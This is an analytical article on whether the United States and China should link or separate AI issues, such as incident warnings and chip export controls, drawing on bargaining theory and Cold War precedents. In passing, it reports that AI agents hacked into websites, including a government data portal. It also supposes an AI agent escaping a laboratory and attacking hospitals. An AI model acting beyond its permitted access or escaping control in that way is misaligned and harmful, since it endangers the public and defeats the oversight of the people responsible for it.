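# Issue linkage and issue separation in international cooperation on AI

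## What it means to link or separate issues

Issue linkage means making agreement, or continued compliance, on one issue depend on another issue. Issue separation means that states negotiate, settle and enforce each issue on its own, whatever happens on the others. Diplomats have faced this choice over arms, trade, the oceans and the climate. It came up again in 2026 in talks between the United States and China on artificial intelligence.

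In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents (the "incident channel" from here on), according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Two such rivals could separate the issues, agreeing on the incident channel first and leaving chip exports aside, or link them by bargaining over both at once. An incident channel alone is fairly quick to agree on and helps both sides. But a government that badly wants the channel might have made a larger concession to get it, and a separate deal gives the other side no chance to ask for one. Linking the issues makes that trade possible, but a dispute about chips could then leave the rivals with no channel.

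### Four choices behind one word

Calling two issues "linked" can refer to any of four choices that governments make. The first is which issues to negotiate together, with the same delegations and the same pool of possible trades. The second is whether to make one agreement conditional on another. Several issues that the parties must accept or reject together form a package. The third is whether to respond to a breach by withdrawing cooperation on that issue only or on others too. The fourth is the order in which agreements take effect.

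Governments can link two issues in one respect and separate them in another. For example, two governments could agree to a warning line and chip licences in one package, then open the line the next month and release the licences a year later. They could also negotiate the two agreements separately and sign them years apart, but still threaten to cut the line over smuggled chips.

The most harmful confusion is probably between putting issues in order and separating them. In November 2026, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Washington and Beijing might build trust by beginning with "something relatively easy", such as farm trade. His suggestion concerns order and leaves open whether a later deal on chips would depend on the farm deal. "Starting small" means beginning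 with low-stakes cooperation and raising the stakes only if the parties keep to it, so the later step depends on how they behaved in the earlier one. A negotiator can therefore believe both that the easy issue should come first and that the hard issue should depend on it.

The US-China talks of autumn 2026 linked some issues and separated others. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026), so AI was discussed in the same forum as tariffs. But US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda for the AI talks (The Jakarta Post, *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier*, 2026). Days later he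 said that the American side had also taken national-security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks (The Korea Times, *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, 2026).

Even when an issue is kept off the agenda, a government can react to it in another area, without a package deal or joint negotiations. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 in retaliation for wider chip curbs, and has since suspended the ban under a trade truce. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

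Such retaliation strictly punishes a breach only if the other side had promised something, and governments dispute whether a promise was made. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that when the United States tightened its chip rules again in November 2026, China's commerce ministry said the new rules went against understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. Beijing was claiming a breach on an issue that Greer had described as off the table two months earlier.

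### How scholars divide linkage

Scholars also use "linkage" to describe different choices. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) defines it as negotiating several issues at the same time for joint settlement. *The Politics of Linkage* (Stein 1980) defines it as a state making its conduct on one issue depend on another state's behaviour in a different area, which requires no negotiation. Evidence that joint negotiation helps states reach agreements does not necessarily show that threats across issues help too.

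The economist Giovanni Maggi distinguishes between these in his 2016 handbook chapter "Issue Linkage". Vaaßen (2022), in *The scope of international agreements*, summarises his division as follows.

In negotiation linkage, the parties negotiate two issues in one bargain so that they can trade a concession on one for a concession on the other. One example is "chips for safety", a proposed exchange in which the United States would ease chip export controls and China would accept AI safety commitments.

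Enforcement linkage means that a violation on one issue also brings sanctions on another. It matters because no court can compel a great power to keep its word, so the threat of losing future cooperation has to deter violations instead. Economists usually model it with repeated games, in which the same players interact many times and can punish earlier violations. For instance, *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) extends the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that a defection over one issue can set off a breakdown in cooperation over another.

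Under participation linkage, a state that stays out of one agreement loses benefits on another issue, even though it has broken no promise. Vaaßen's example is the climate club proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, in which members would cut emissions and charge import duties on goods from non-members. An AI counterpart would let only states in a model-testing agreement buy certain chips. This type matters less than the others in talks between two powers, but it would become more important if Washington and Beijing wanted third countries to join.

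Economists call issue separation "ringfencing". The choice between linkage and ringfencing also affects a state's options when it wants to leave. In the model in *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2023), a country that has pooled two issues in one agreement cannot quit only one of them. If one part turns out badly, the country must either put up with it or lose the good part too. Under ringfencing, it can drop the bad agreement and keep the other. Real treaties can have finer exit rules, and an AI agreement could let either side suspend the chip clauses while the warning line stays open.

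Vaaßen reads Maggi as saying that most theoretical work favours linkage. In practice, states keep issues separate far more often than they link them. Governments may be missing gains from linkage, or the models may leave out difficulties such as coordinating specialists who each know only their own subject. The gap between theory and practice is hard to measure because outsiders often cannot tell whether two agreements were linked.

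*Why Collaborate?* (Haas 1980) argues that officials come to see two issues as connected in large part because knowledge changes, which alters what governments want and so redefines the issues themselves. Haas's distinction between tactical and substantive linkage follows from this. Tactical linkage joins issues for leverage. One side ties something the other wants to something it wants itself, and the two issues need have nothing else in common. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried to make progress on nuclear arms control depend on Soviet restraint in Africa. Substantive linkage joins issues because they are connected in fact, so that settling one will not work, or will work badly, without settling the other.

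The link between chip exports and limits on AI training is substantive. A training limit would most likely cap computing power, and checking compliance would require some idea of how many chips a country has. A link between chip exports and a hotline for warnings is closer to tactical, since the hotline would work the same regardless of how many chips China buys.

The boundary is open to argument. Haas thought that the United Nations negotiations on the law of the sea had packaged their issues prematurely, because the issues had only their location on or under the water in common. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post that quotes him, rejects this view as plainly wrong. The criticism has merit for at least some of the issues, because a coastal state that extends its territorial sea changes both who may fish there and how foreign warships may pass.

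New knowledge is also changing which issues count as separate in AI. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents, AI programs that carry out tasks online, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that if such agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A company's control over its own software had looked like a commercial or regulatory matter, but after those hacks it is hard to discuss military warning without also discussing that control.

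### The issues on the AI agenda

Whether to link an issue depends mostly on two properties. One is the stakes, meaning how much a state loses if the other side breaks its promise. The other is whether the agreement changes future power, especially the capability lead, which is how far one side's AI systems and computing power are ahead of the other's. Officials often state the lead in months. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, put it at three to six months in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*.

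The table sorts the main issues by these properties. The placements are rough judgements and would depend heavily on the text of an actual agreement.

| Issue | What an agreement might require | Stakes if one side breaks it | Effect on future power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | A prompt call when an AI system causes serious harm across a border | Low on most days, very high in a crisis | Little |
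| Human control of military decisions | People, and no AI system, decide on nuclear use and major cyberattacks | Very high | Little for nuclear weapons, more for other forces |
| Misuse by non-state groups | Safeguards against help with biological or other weapons | High, for both sides | Little |
| Model testing | Shared methods for testing models before release | Moderate | Some, if tests reveal what a model can do |
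| Chip exports | Licences to buy advanced chips or rent them abroad | Moderate at first, growing as chips accumulate | Large |
| Model weights | Protection against theft, or rules on sharing | High, since nobody can recall a copy | Large |
| Limits on training | A ceiling on computing power, or a ban on some kinds of system | Very high | Very large |

The model weights listed in the table are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Distillation is a slower way to copy, which involves training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of maliciously distilling American products, and the Chinese embassy in Washington has called such allegations baseless, according to The Straits Times. Limits on training could take the form of a ban on AI that improves itself, which the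 American congressman Ro Khanna urged that month. He also asked for safeguards against misuse for weapons, an issue that belongs several rows higher in the table and on which an agreement would be far easier to sign.

An issue's stakes do not always match its effect on the balance of power. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches concerns the worst outcome on the list, but a government that makes it gives up almost nothing it wants to do. Each chip shipment is minor compared with a nuclear war, but shipments add up and change what the buyer can demand in the next round of talks. An agreement that shifts power this way also changes the terms of later bargains, which is a reason to doubt any ranking of issues as simply "easy" or "hard".

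### Tools from bargaining theory

The arguments for and against linkage draw on a handful of concepts. The payoffs and discount factors in the worked examples below are invented.

The disagreement point is what each side gets if no agreement is reached. Without a deal on chips, for example, China falls back on its own manufacturers. That fallback seems to be improving: the research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026, as The Korea Times reported, with the foreign share down from 34 to 21 percent. (Market share is a crude measure here, because American controls themselves keep foreign chips out.)

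A side's gain from a deal is the deal's value to that side minus that side's disagreement point. If a deal is worth 7 to a government that would have 4 without it, the gain is 3. No government should sign a deal that gives it a negative gain, however good the deal looks in total.

The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash set out in 1950, picks one deal out of the many that would leave both sides better off. Write $u_A$ and $u_B$ for what sides A and B get from a deal, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ for their disagreement points. The solution is the feasible deal that maximises the product of the two gains:

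$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B), \quad \text{with } u_A \ge d_A \text{ and } u_B \ge d_B.$$

Suppose three draft agreements offer gains to A and B of (6, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 7). The products of these gains are 6, 9 and 7, so the solution is the second draft, even though the other two have larger sums. Multiplying works better than adding here because the two sides' gains have no common unit. Measuring B's gains in units a tenth the size would multiply every product by ten without changing their ranking, but it could change which sum is largest.

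The formula also shows why fallbacks matter. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and their disagreement points, what each would get without a deal, are 20 and 40. Agreement creates a surplus of 40, which they split equally, so A gets 40 and B gets 60. If B's disagreement point rises to 60, the surplus shrinks to 20, and A gets 30 while B gets 70. B gets more of the same total because it needs the deal less.

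Nash showed that only his bargaining rule meets four conditions: it never passes over a deal that both sides would prefer, it treats sides in identical positions alike, it does not depend on the units used to measure each side's gains, and it selects the same deal if an option that was not chosen is removed. The rule is more a benchmark than a forecast. It assumes that each side knows what the other wants and that both will carry out the deal.

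The discount factor, $\delta$, bears on that last assumption. It is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of benefit in the next period. A benefit of 1 every period, starting now and continuing forever, is worth $1/(1-\delta)$ today, which is 10 if $\delta$ is 0.9 and 2 if $\delta$ is 0.5. A government with a low discount factor places less value on future cooperation, so it has more reason to cheat now. Impatience lowers $\delta$, and so does any serious chance that the relationship will end, for instance because leaders expect the AI race to be decided within a few years.

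A commitment problem arises when two sides fail to make a bargain they both prefer because one of them would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself to keep it. Suppose the United States ships chips this year in return for a Chinese promise to limit training next year. Once the chips are in Chinese data centres, China has what it bargained for, and keeping the promise would only be a disadvantage. American negotiators can foresee this, so they may refuse to ship the chips even if the whole exchange would leave both countries better off.

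## The case for settling smaller issues first and apart

Some promises hardly raise the commitment problem, because neither side would gain much by breaking them later. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American hospitals, Beijing would want Washington to know that it was an accident, and Washington would not have to offer concessions on chips to get the warning. Supporters of issue separation would start with agreements like this, where the two sides' interests already overlap. They would settle one, keep it separate from disputes over chips and tariffs, and then move on to the next.

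The case for settling smaller issues first and separately contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that small agreements are good in themselves. A warning line that prevents a single mistaken retaliation is worth the trouble, even if no treaty ever follows. The second, much stronger claim is that small agreements make large ones possible. The historical evidence for the first claim is better than for the second.

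### Functionalism and graduated steps

The historian David Mitrany gave the idea its classic form in *A Working Peace System* (1943). His theory, functionalism, was that states should cooperate one task at a time, with a separate international agency for each task, such as managing shipping or aviation. Governments that would never accept a world constitution might accept such an agency, because they all need the job done and specialists from different countries can often agree on how to do it. According to Theiler's *International functionalism and democracy* (2022), Mitrany's plan was for the agencies to supplant the system of states.

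*David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998), an appreciation of his life and work, credits him with influencing the specialised agencies of the United Nations. These agencies do useful work but have not made their members noticeably less sovereign. Ernst Haas, who later distinguished tactical from substantive linkage, reworked functionalism in a 1958 study of the European Coal and Steel Community. His version relied on "spillover", the pressure on governments that integrate one sector to integrate neighbouring sectors too. Haas later called the theory obsolete, then withdrew that judgement. The community's members were allies, so their experience is weak evidence about rivals.

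The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported on a talk at Harvard by the psychologist Charles Osgood. He said that every move in the Cold War produced a matching military move and a matching hostile image, which made disarmament talks seem futile. But he thought that if each side copied the other's threats so promptly, it might also copy a peaceful gesture. He suggested, for example, making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

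His 1962 book turned this into a plan that he called GRIT, short for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. One side takes a conciliatory step without waiting for a deal. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough to leave the country safe, but large enough to convince the adversary that something had really changed. If the adversary answered with a comparable step, the next one could be bigger. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of his rules from the book, which amount to this:

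1. The risk in each step depends on how far the other side has answered the earlier ones.
2. The steps vary in kind and place, and include cultural, scientific, economic and legal measures as well as disarmament.
3. Until the announcement, the other side cannot predict what the next step will be, or where and when it will come.
4. The side taking the steps sincerely wants to reduce tension, since a pretence would soon become apparent.
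5. It announces each step publicly beforehand, as part of a deliberate policy, and invites some response.
6. It keeps going for a considerable time, even if no answer comes at once or tension rises elsewhere.

Osgood's last rule is a form of issue separation, since under it a crisis over Berlin should not stop a step on weapons tests. His first rule is to start small. In a 1980 article he expanded the list to ten criteria and, as the nonproliferation specialist Sarah Bidgood notes, put much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first in case the other defects.

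The usual example is the summer of 1963, when President Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Clinton St. Quarterly recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev halted production of strategic bombers five days later, and that negotiators agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech. A treaty banning tests in the atmosphere followed. It's less clear that Osgood's plan, GRIT, had anything to do with these steps. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later, although Bidgood notes that Kennedy's papers record that a correspondent in Ann Arbor had sent a copy of the book. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments the previous autumn, so they may have been ready to ease tensions anyway.

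The exchange stalled within months. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose account Clinton St. Quarterly follows, thought it had succeeded too well, because the Soviets had begun to offer initiatives of their own and Washington would have had to answer them just as West Germany was protesting and an election year was starting. On this account, the small steps worked, but they stopped when the next ones threatened to be politically harder.

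### How a small agreement could help

Supporters rely on four mechanisms, and a government could accept some of them without the others.

A small agreement lets each side learn whether the other keeps its promises. Two governments might promise to warn each other about serious AI incidents, with neither sure that the other will call. If an incident happens and a prompt, accurate call comes, the government that receives it has better evidence than a communiqué could provide, and can risk somewhat more on the next promise. If no call comes, it has lost little by trying and has still learned something useful. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, as Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalled in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. American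 planners learned how far they could rely on that line before a worse crisis.

The weakness is that keeping an easy promise gives little evidence that a state would keep a hard one. Bidgood cites this objection from Nicholas Wheeler, who points out that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state will stay trustworthy as the stakes rise and exploiting the other side becomes more tempting. Formal models of trust address this problem.

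Small agreements also create working contacts and procedures. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, worries that one government could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack and have very little time to find out. It would then help if officials knew whom to call and both sides used the same terms. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao proposes joint or parallel exercises on such scenarios and talks on terminology. She expects these to build familiarity between experts and eventually a minimal level of trust.

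Terminology is probably a more important place to start than it sounds. Kimmel observes that when Xi Jinping calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he could mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology and national security. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and the Tsinghua centre have held twelve rounds of unofficial talks, which produced a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) praises the glossary but concedes that no mechanism carries its definitions into the work of the American standards agency. It adds that the researchers who attend such talks and the analysts who brief Congress work largely apart from each other. An older criticism of Mitrany also applies here. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?* finds his work too confident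 that debate among experts can resolve political conflicts. Contacts help governments carry out what they already want to do, but there is much less evidence that they change what governments want.

Separation is also supposed to protect an agreement from disputes over other issues. If chips and incident warnings each have their own forum, staff and text, a government angry about chips can express its anger in the chip talks. Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at the same Tsinghua centre, made a mild version of this argument in May 2026 in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, saying that keeping chip exports for separate meetings might create a better atmosphere.

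Separate talks have a mixed record. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks survived a pandemic, a trade war, a crisis in the Taiwan Strait and two changes of American president, according to China Focus, while cooperation on climate, which had depended on leaders' sponsorship, shrank when the first Trump administration withdrew that sponsorship. However, private foundations paid for the talks, so neither government had a budget or a mandate to withdraw. Official channels have done worse. China's reaction to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan went beyond the hotline. Kimmel recalls that Beijing also suspended law-enforcement dialogues and the climate talks, which had no connection with Taiwan. A separate text therefore protects an agreement only if both governments choose to leave it alone. Supporters of separation can fairly reply that a package would have given Beijing one more reason to suspend cooperation.

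Even advocates of separating issues do not expect to keep them completely apart. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, says that progress would be easier if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. The request is reasonable, but it makes cooperation on safety depend partly on restraint over technology exports, which is a weak form of linkage.

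Finally, a small agenda is easier to finish than a large one. In a hypothetical negotiation, two governments discuss five issues and have an 80 percent chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. If they accept only a complete package, their chance of reaching any agreement is $0.8^5$, or about 33 percent. If they settle each issue separately, they can expect to agree on four of the five and are almost certain to agree on at least one. This calculation assumes that negotiating the issues together does not change the odds of agreeing on each. Supporters of linkage reject that assumption because a concession on one issue might make agreement on another possible.

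A short agenda also makes it easier to send the right people. The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side, according to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted.

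### What supporters proposed for AI in 2026

The 2026 proposals overlap heavily in topic. Xiao would begin with misuse by non-state groups, where the two governments might list critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. She would add a regular technical working group on malfunctions, and emergency contacts in the relevant agencies that could later grow into a crisis mechanism. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026), choose cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could damage infrastructure. Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would start with how to test models for extreme risks, but neither side would share its methods for getting models to disclose sensitive data.

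Military matters are more delicate, and Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, thinks mutual transparency about nuclear forces is out of reach for now. He would build on the understanding Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. He suggests bringing in Britain, France and Russia, and perhaps extending the understanding to other strategic weapons after unofficial talks have worked out which ones. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants China and the United States to identify red lines both can accept.

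MacCarthy and Schonander are more cautious about form. They want each side to explain how it assesses and reduces a risk, without negotiating or making its own safeguards conditional on the other's. They call this approach "parallel," a term they take from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie. Their model is the same 2024 nuclear statement. Each government already thought human control wise for its own reasons, so the two governments only had to negotiate when and where to say so. The parallel approach avoids the commitment problem because neither side has to commit to anything. It also means leaving out subjects that either side would see as an attempt to gain ground. MacCarthy and Schonander would not press China to restrict its open models, which anyone can download and modify, because Beijing would see that as a way to hold back its AI industry. They would also keep export controls and Chinese access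 to the strongest American models off the agenda.

Singer also rejects trading chips for safety, and calls a grand bargain that eases US–China competition in AI "neither realistic nor desirable". He gives little direct argument for this, but the rest of his article supplies a reason. Chinese institutions have begun to take extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, described the results as similar to his company's. If China has its own reasons to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic, the United States would be handing over chips for something it could get without them.

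Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks China treats the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Once Washington agreed to make concessions in return for safety measures, Beijing would have a reason to withhold some measures to bargain with.

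This argument is persuasive for warnings, testing and misuse by terrorists. It is much weaker for a ceiling on training, which China would not adopt for its own benefit while it is trying to catch up. Singer's reasoning shows that states can settle the easy issues without offering anything in return, but it doesn't explain how they would reach agreement on the hard ones.

People with opposing aims also support separation. Sun would discuss chips in a separate forum to improve the mood of the safety talks. McGuire would keep chips out of those talks so that Washington could tighten the controls further and extend its lead. But Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, argues that openly denying China technology would make technical dialogue on safety harder. The two governments could agree to discuss chips separately and still disagree completely about chip policy.

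Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six participants in unofficial ("Track II") expert talks on AI safety, to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that an official dialogue could make meaningful progress on the topic, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

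Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But for the former officials, only two of the twelve topics came out above 50 percent on feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- the danger that AI models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
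- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel's evidence is limited, since his sample was only thirteen people, found through his professional connections and referrals, and the experienced negotiators among them were all American. Still, the officials were strikingly pessimistic. They put the odds of progress at even or worse on three of the four leading topics, and nearly every proposal treats those three as the easy place to begin. This could be a reason to keep the agenda small, since a larger one would presumably do worse. The result for nuclear risk also suggests that a feasible issue is not necessarily a minor one.

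### Whether small steps lead to large ones

Kimmel hopes that a working group could begin with information sharing that requires little from either side and "ratchet up" into real technical and political cooperation. The main reason for doubt, he reports, is that both governments may prefer to talk and do nothing. A dialogue gives them something to announce after a difficult summit, lets them look responsible, and can delay anything binding. Some agreements are little more than announcements. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, a promise Kimmel calls short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

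A small agreement can make the larger problem look solved. The 1963 test ban left underground testing legal, and a critic quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly thought its ultimate effect was to legitimise testing. Supporters of settling smaller issues first can answer that a small agreement displaces a large one only if the large one was available. Kimmel doubts that it is, because he thinks China may see proposals for declared computing power and a pause in training as a covert way to contain it. If he is right, the realistic alternative to a modest agreement on biological weapons is no agreement.

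A more practical difficulty is that political attention is limited. Leaders meet rarely, and Xiao notes that companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI, while only governments have the authority to act on it. The few officials who understand the subject might spend two years on definitions and contact lists while the technology changes. The reply is that waiting will not give governments more such officials, and that people who have worked together on a narrow problem would be better prepared for a harder one. This seems right if there is time, but Osgood's sixth rule asks for patience over a considerable period, which is a serious drawback if AI capabilities are advancing quickly.

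The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, worries that small steps will lead to larger commitments. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, warns that productive talks can drift into binding constraints, which hurt whichever side keeps them. It gives two examples. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 and began building without limits, after the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a vast weapons programme. Inspectors could at least measure a battleship's tonnage, but R Street thinks AI has no equivalent measure.

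These cases are good evidence that limits fail when one side can leave or cheat without losing much, but they do little to support the claim about drift, since neither traces how modest talks turned into a binding treaty. R Street itself supports much of what advocates of small steps want, including crisis channels, voluntary norms and continuous dialogue, as long as nobody signs an enforceable limit.

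MacCarthy and Schonander can largely accept that condition, because their dialogue would bind nobody. But talks designed to avoid commitments may be useful for years without bringing a commitment any closer, and they allow for red lines only "eventually", after a gradual return of trust. Kimmel cannot give R Street the same assurance, because he wants information sharing to lay the foundation for more ambitious arrangements.

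## The case for linking issues in one bargain

Supporters of issue linkage argue that some agreements are possible only as packages, because each part alone would leave one side worse off while the whole would leave both better off. China, for example, has no reason of its own to accept a ceiling on AI training, so supporters conclude that the United States would have to offer something in return.

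### Exchange across issues

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, took the argument for linkage from the economic theory of exchange. Two people trade goods when each values what they get more than what they give up, and governments can trade concessions for the same reason. Two governments with identical priorities would have nothing to trade, and both sides gain most when each gives up something it cares little about for something it cares about a lot.

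Governments seldom pay rivals in cash to cooperate. If Washington valued China's safety commitments more than Beijing minded making them, it could in principle buy them with what economists call a side payment. But Congress would be unlikely to vote money for Beijing to test Chinese models, and China could spend the money on weapons. Washington could instead offer a concession on another issue, which leaders can defend at home as a fair exchange. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, call transfers and issue linkage probably the most popular proposals for getting large groups of countries to cooperate.

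Suppose China commits to much more than a warning line. Chinese companies would test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and Beijing would report serious accidents inside its own laboratories, which would embarrass it. In return, the United States would ease China's access to advanced chips. The table uses invented numbers to show each side's gain or loss compared with no deal.

| Deal | United States | China | Result |
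|---|---|---|---|
| China's testing and incident commitments alone | +6 | −2 | China refuses |
| Eased chip access alone | −2 | +6 | The United States refuses |
| Both together | +4 | +4 | Both accept |
| Both together, if chip access costs the United States 7 | −1 | +4 | The United States refuses |

The last row shows that the outcome depends heavily on how much the United States loses by giving up the chips. American officials might put that loss at 7 because they expect the chips to help the Chinese military. Without a side payment, the United States would then end up with −1 and have no reason to agree, even though the two sides together would gain 3. A payment of 2 from China would make the deal worthwhile for both, leaving the United States with +1 and China with +2.

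A smaller package might work instead. Suppose the United States grants only a fraction $f$ of the chip access, and its value to China and its harm to the United States shrink in proportion. The United States then gains $6 - 7f$ and China gains $6f - 2$, so both benefit when $f$ is between one third and six sevenths. The Nash bargaining solution puts $f$ at about 0.6, with gains of roughly 1.8 for the United States and 1.6 for China. The actual harm may not shrink in proportion, since a few thousand chips could be enough for a weapons laboratory. Still, rejecting full access does not by itself justify rejecting partial access.

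Trading concessions across issues can also improve deals that governments would accept anyway. Suppose the United States and China disagree about how quickly to report an AI incident and how much detail to give. Getting its way on speed is worth 8 to the United States, and getting its way on detail is worth 2. For China the values are reversed. If they split the difference on each question, each side gets 4 plus 1, or 5. If the United States decides the speed and China decides the detail, each gets 8.

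### Adding and subtracting issues

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the agenda as something negotiators choose, and studied what happens when they add or remove an issue. A change can help both sides, help one at the other's expense, or cause the talks to fail. He describes these effects in terms of the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. In the example above, adding chips to talks on testing creates a zone where there was none.

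Adding an issue can also destroy an agreement. Suppose the two governments are about to agree on a simple warning line worth 2 to each of them. Beijing then insists that the United States also ease its chip controls, at the higher American loss of 7. The new package would give China 8 but leave the United States at 2 − 7 = −5. If Beijing holds to its demand, both countries lose a line they would otherwise have had. Dropping chips from the agenda would restore the agreement, so Sebenius's analysis can support separation as well as linkage.

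Suppose Beijing now adds its testing and incident commitments to the same package. The United States would get 2 + 6 − 7 = +1, and China would get 2 − 2 + 6 = +6. Both prefer this to nothing, so it might pass. But Washington would do better with the warning line alone, which was worth 2. Beijing has turned an agreement that helped both sides equally into a way of obtaining chips. This works only if Washington believes Beijing would give up the line, even though Beijing would also lose 2 by doing so.

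Whether linkage benefits both sides depends on what would have happened without it. Linking two issues can give both sides something new when neither would have been agreed on its own. But if one would have been agreed anyway, the side that links them may just be demanding a concession for something it would have accepted without one.

### The terms of chips for safety

The most direct AI version of this exchange would trade access to chips for safety commitments. Beijing showed interest in chip access at the Geneva talks, though Singer rejects the whole bargain. Anyone pursuing it would have to define which chips and which commitments it covers.

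"Easing controls" could mean licensing chips a generation behind the best, setting an annual quota, or letting Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad. Renting is easier to reverse than selling chips, because the owner of a foreign data centre can cut off a tenant, but the United States cannot recover chips already shipped to China. Renting would therefore be a smaller concession for the United States, though China would value it less for the same reason.

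China's half of the bargain could consist of testing, incident reports and better protection of model weights against theft, all of which China might accept without giving up much. It could also include a ceiling on training. Washington would value a ceiling much more, but it conflicts with the offer of chips, because Chinese companies want advanced chips partly to train larger models. A bargain that allowed the chip sales but banned that use would appeal to Beijing only if China mainly wanted the chips to run existing models or train modest ones.

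Each half would also need a timetable. Shipping the chips first would raise the commitment problem. If the promises came first, Washington could tighten its rules again, as it did in November 2026. The two governments could instead proceed in instalments, making each quarter's licences depend on compliance in the previous quarter. Neither could then gain much by cheating in any one quarter. But the chips from earlier quarters would stay in China and add to its power, a problem that instalments do not solve.

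Finally, one half of the bargain is easier to check than the other. Customs officers can count the chips in a shipment, but it is much harder to tell whether a company tested a model honestly. I expect American negotiators would therefore heavily discount the Chinese commitments, which leaves less room for an exchange.

### Offers of shared benefits

A bargain could also involve things other than chips. In *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?* (2025), Sheng Zhonghua, a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, proposes a "transactional" dialogue on strategic stability. Sheng describes two traps: each government is tempted to neglect regulation to get ahead, and distrust prevents cooperation even when both see that it would benefit them. To escape these traps, Sheng recommends that they identify shared interests, trade fairly on the basis of complementary strengths, compete in different areas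 where possible, and keep talking when relations are bad. According to Sheng, China is strong in applying AI and the United States is strong in research and development.

Complementary strengths are a good starting point for an exchange, and Sheng's proposal is transactional in spirit. But the article does not work out which American concession would be exchanged for which Chinese one, so it contains no package that a government could accept or refuse. It ends by recommending small, incremental steps, and its idea of keeping the dialogue open whatever else happens is closer to issue separation.

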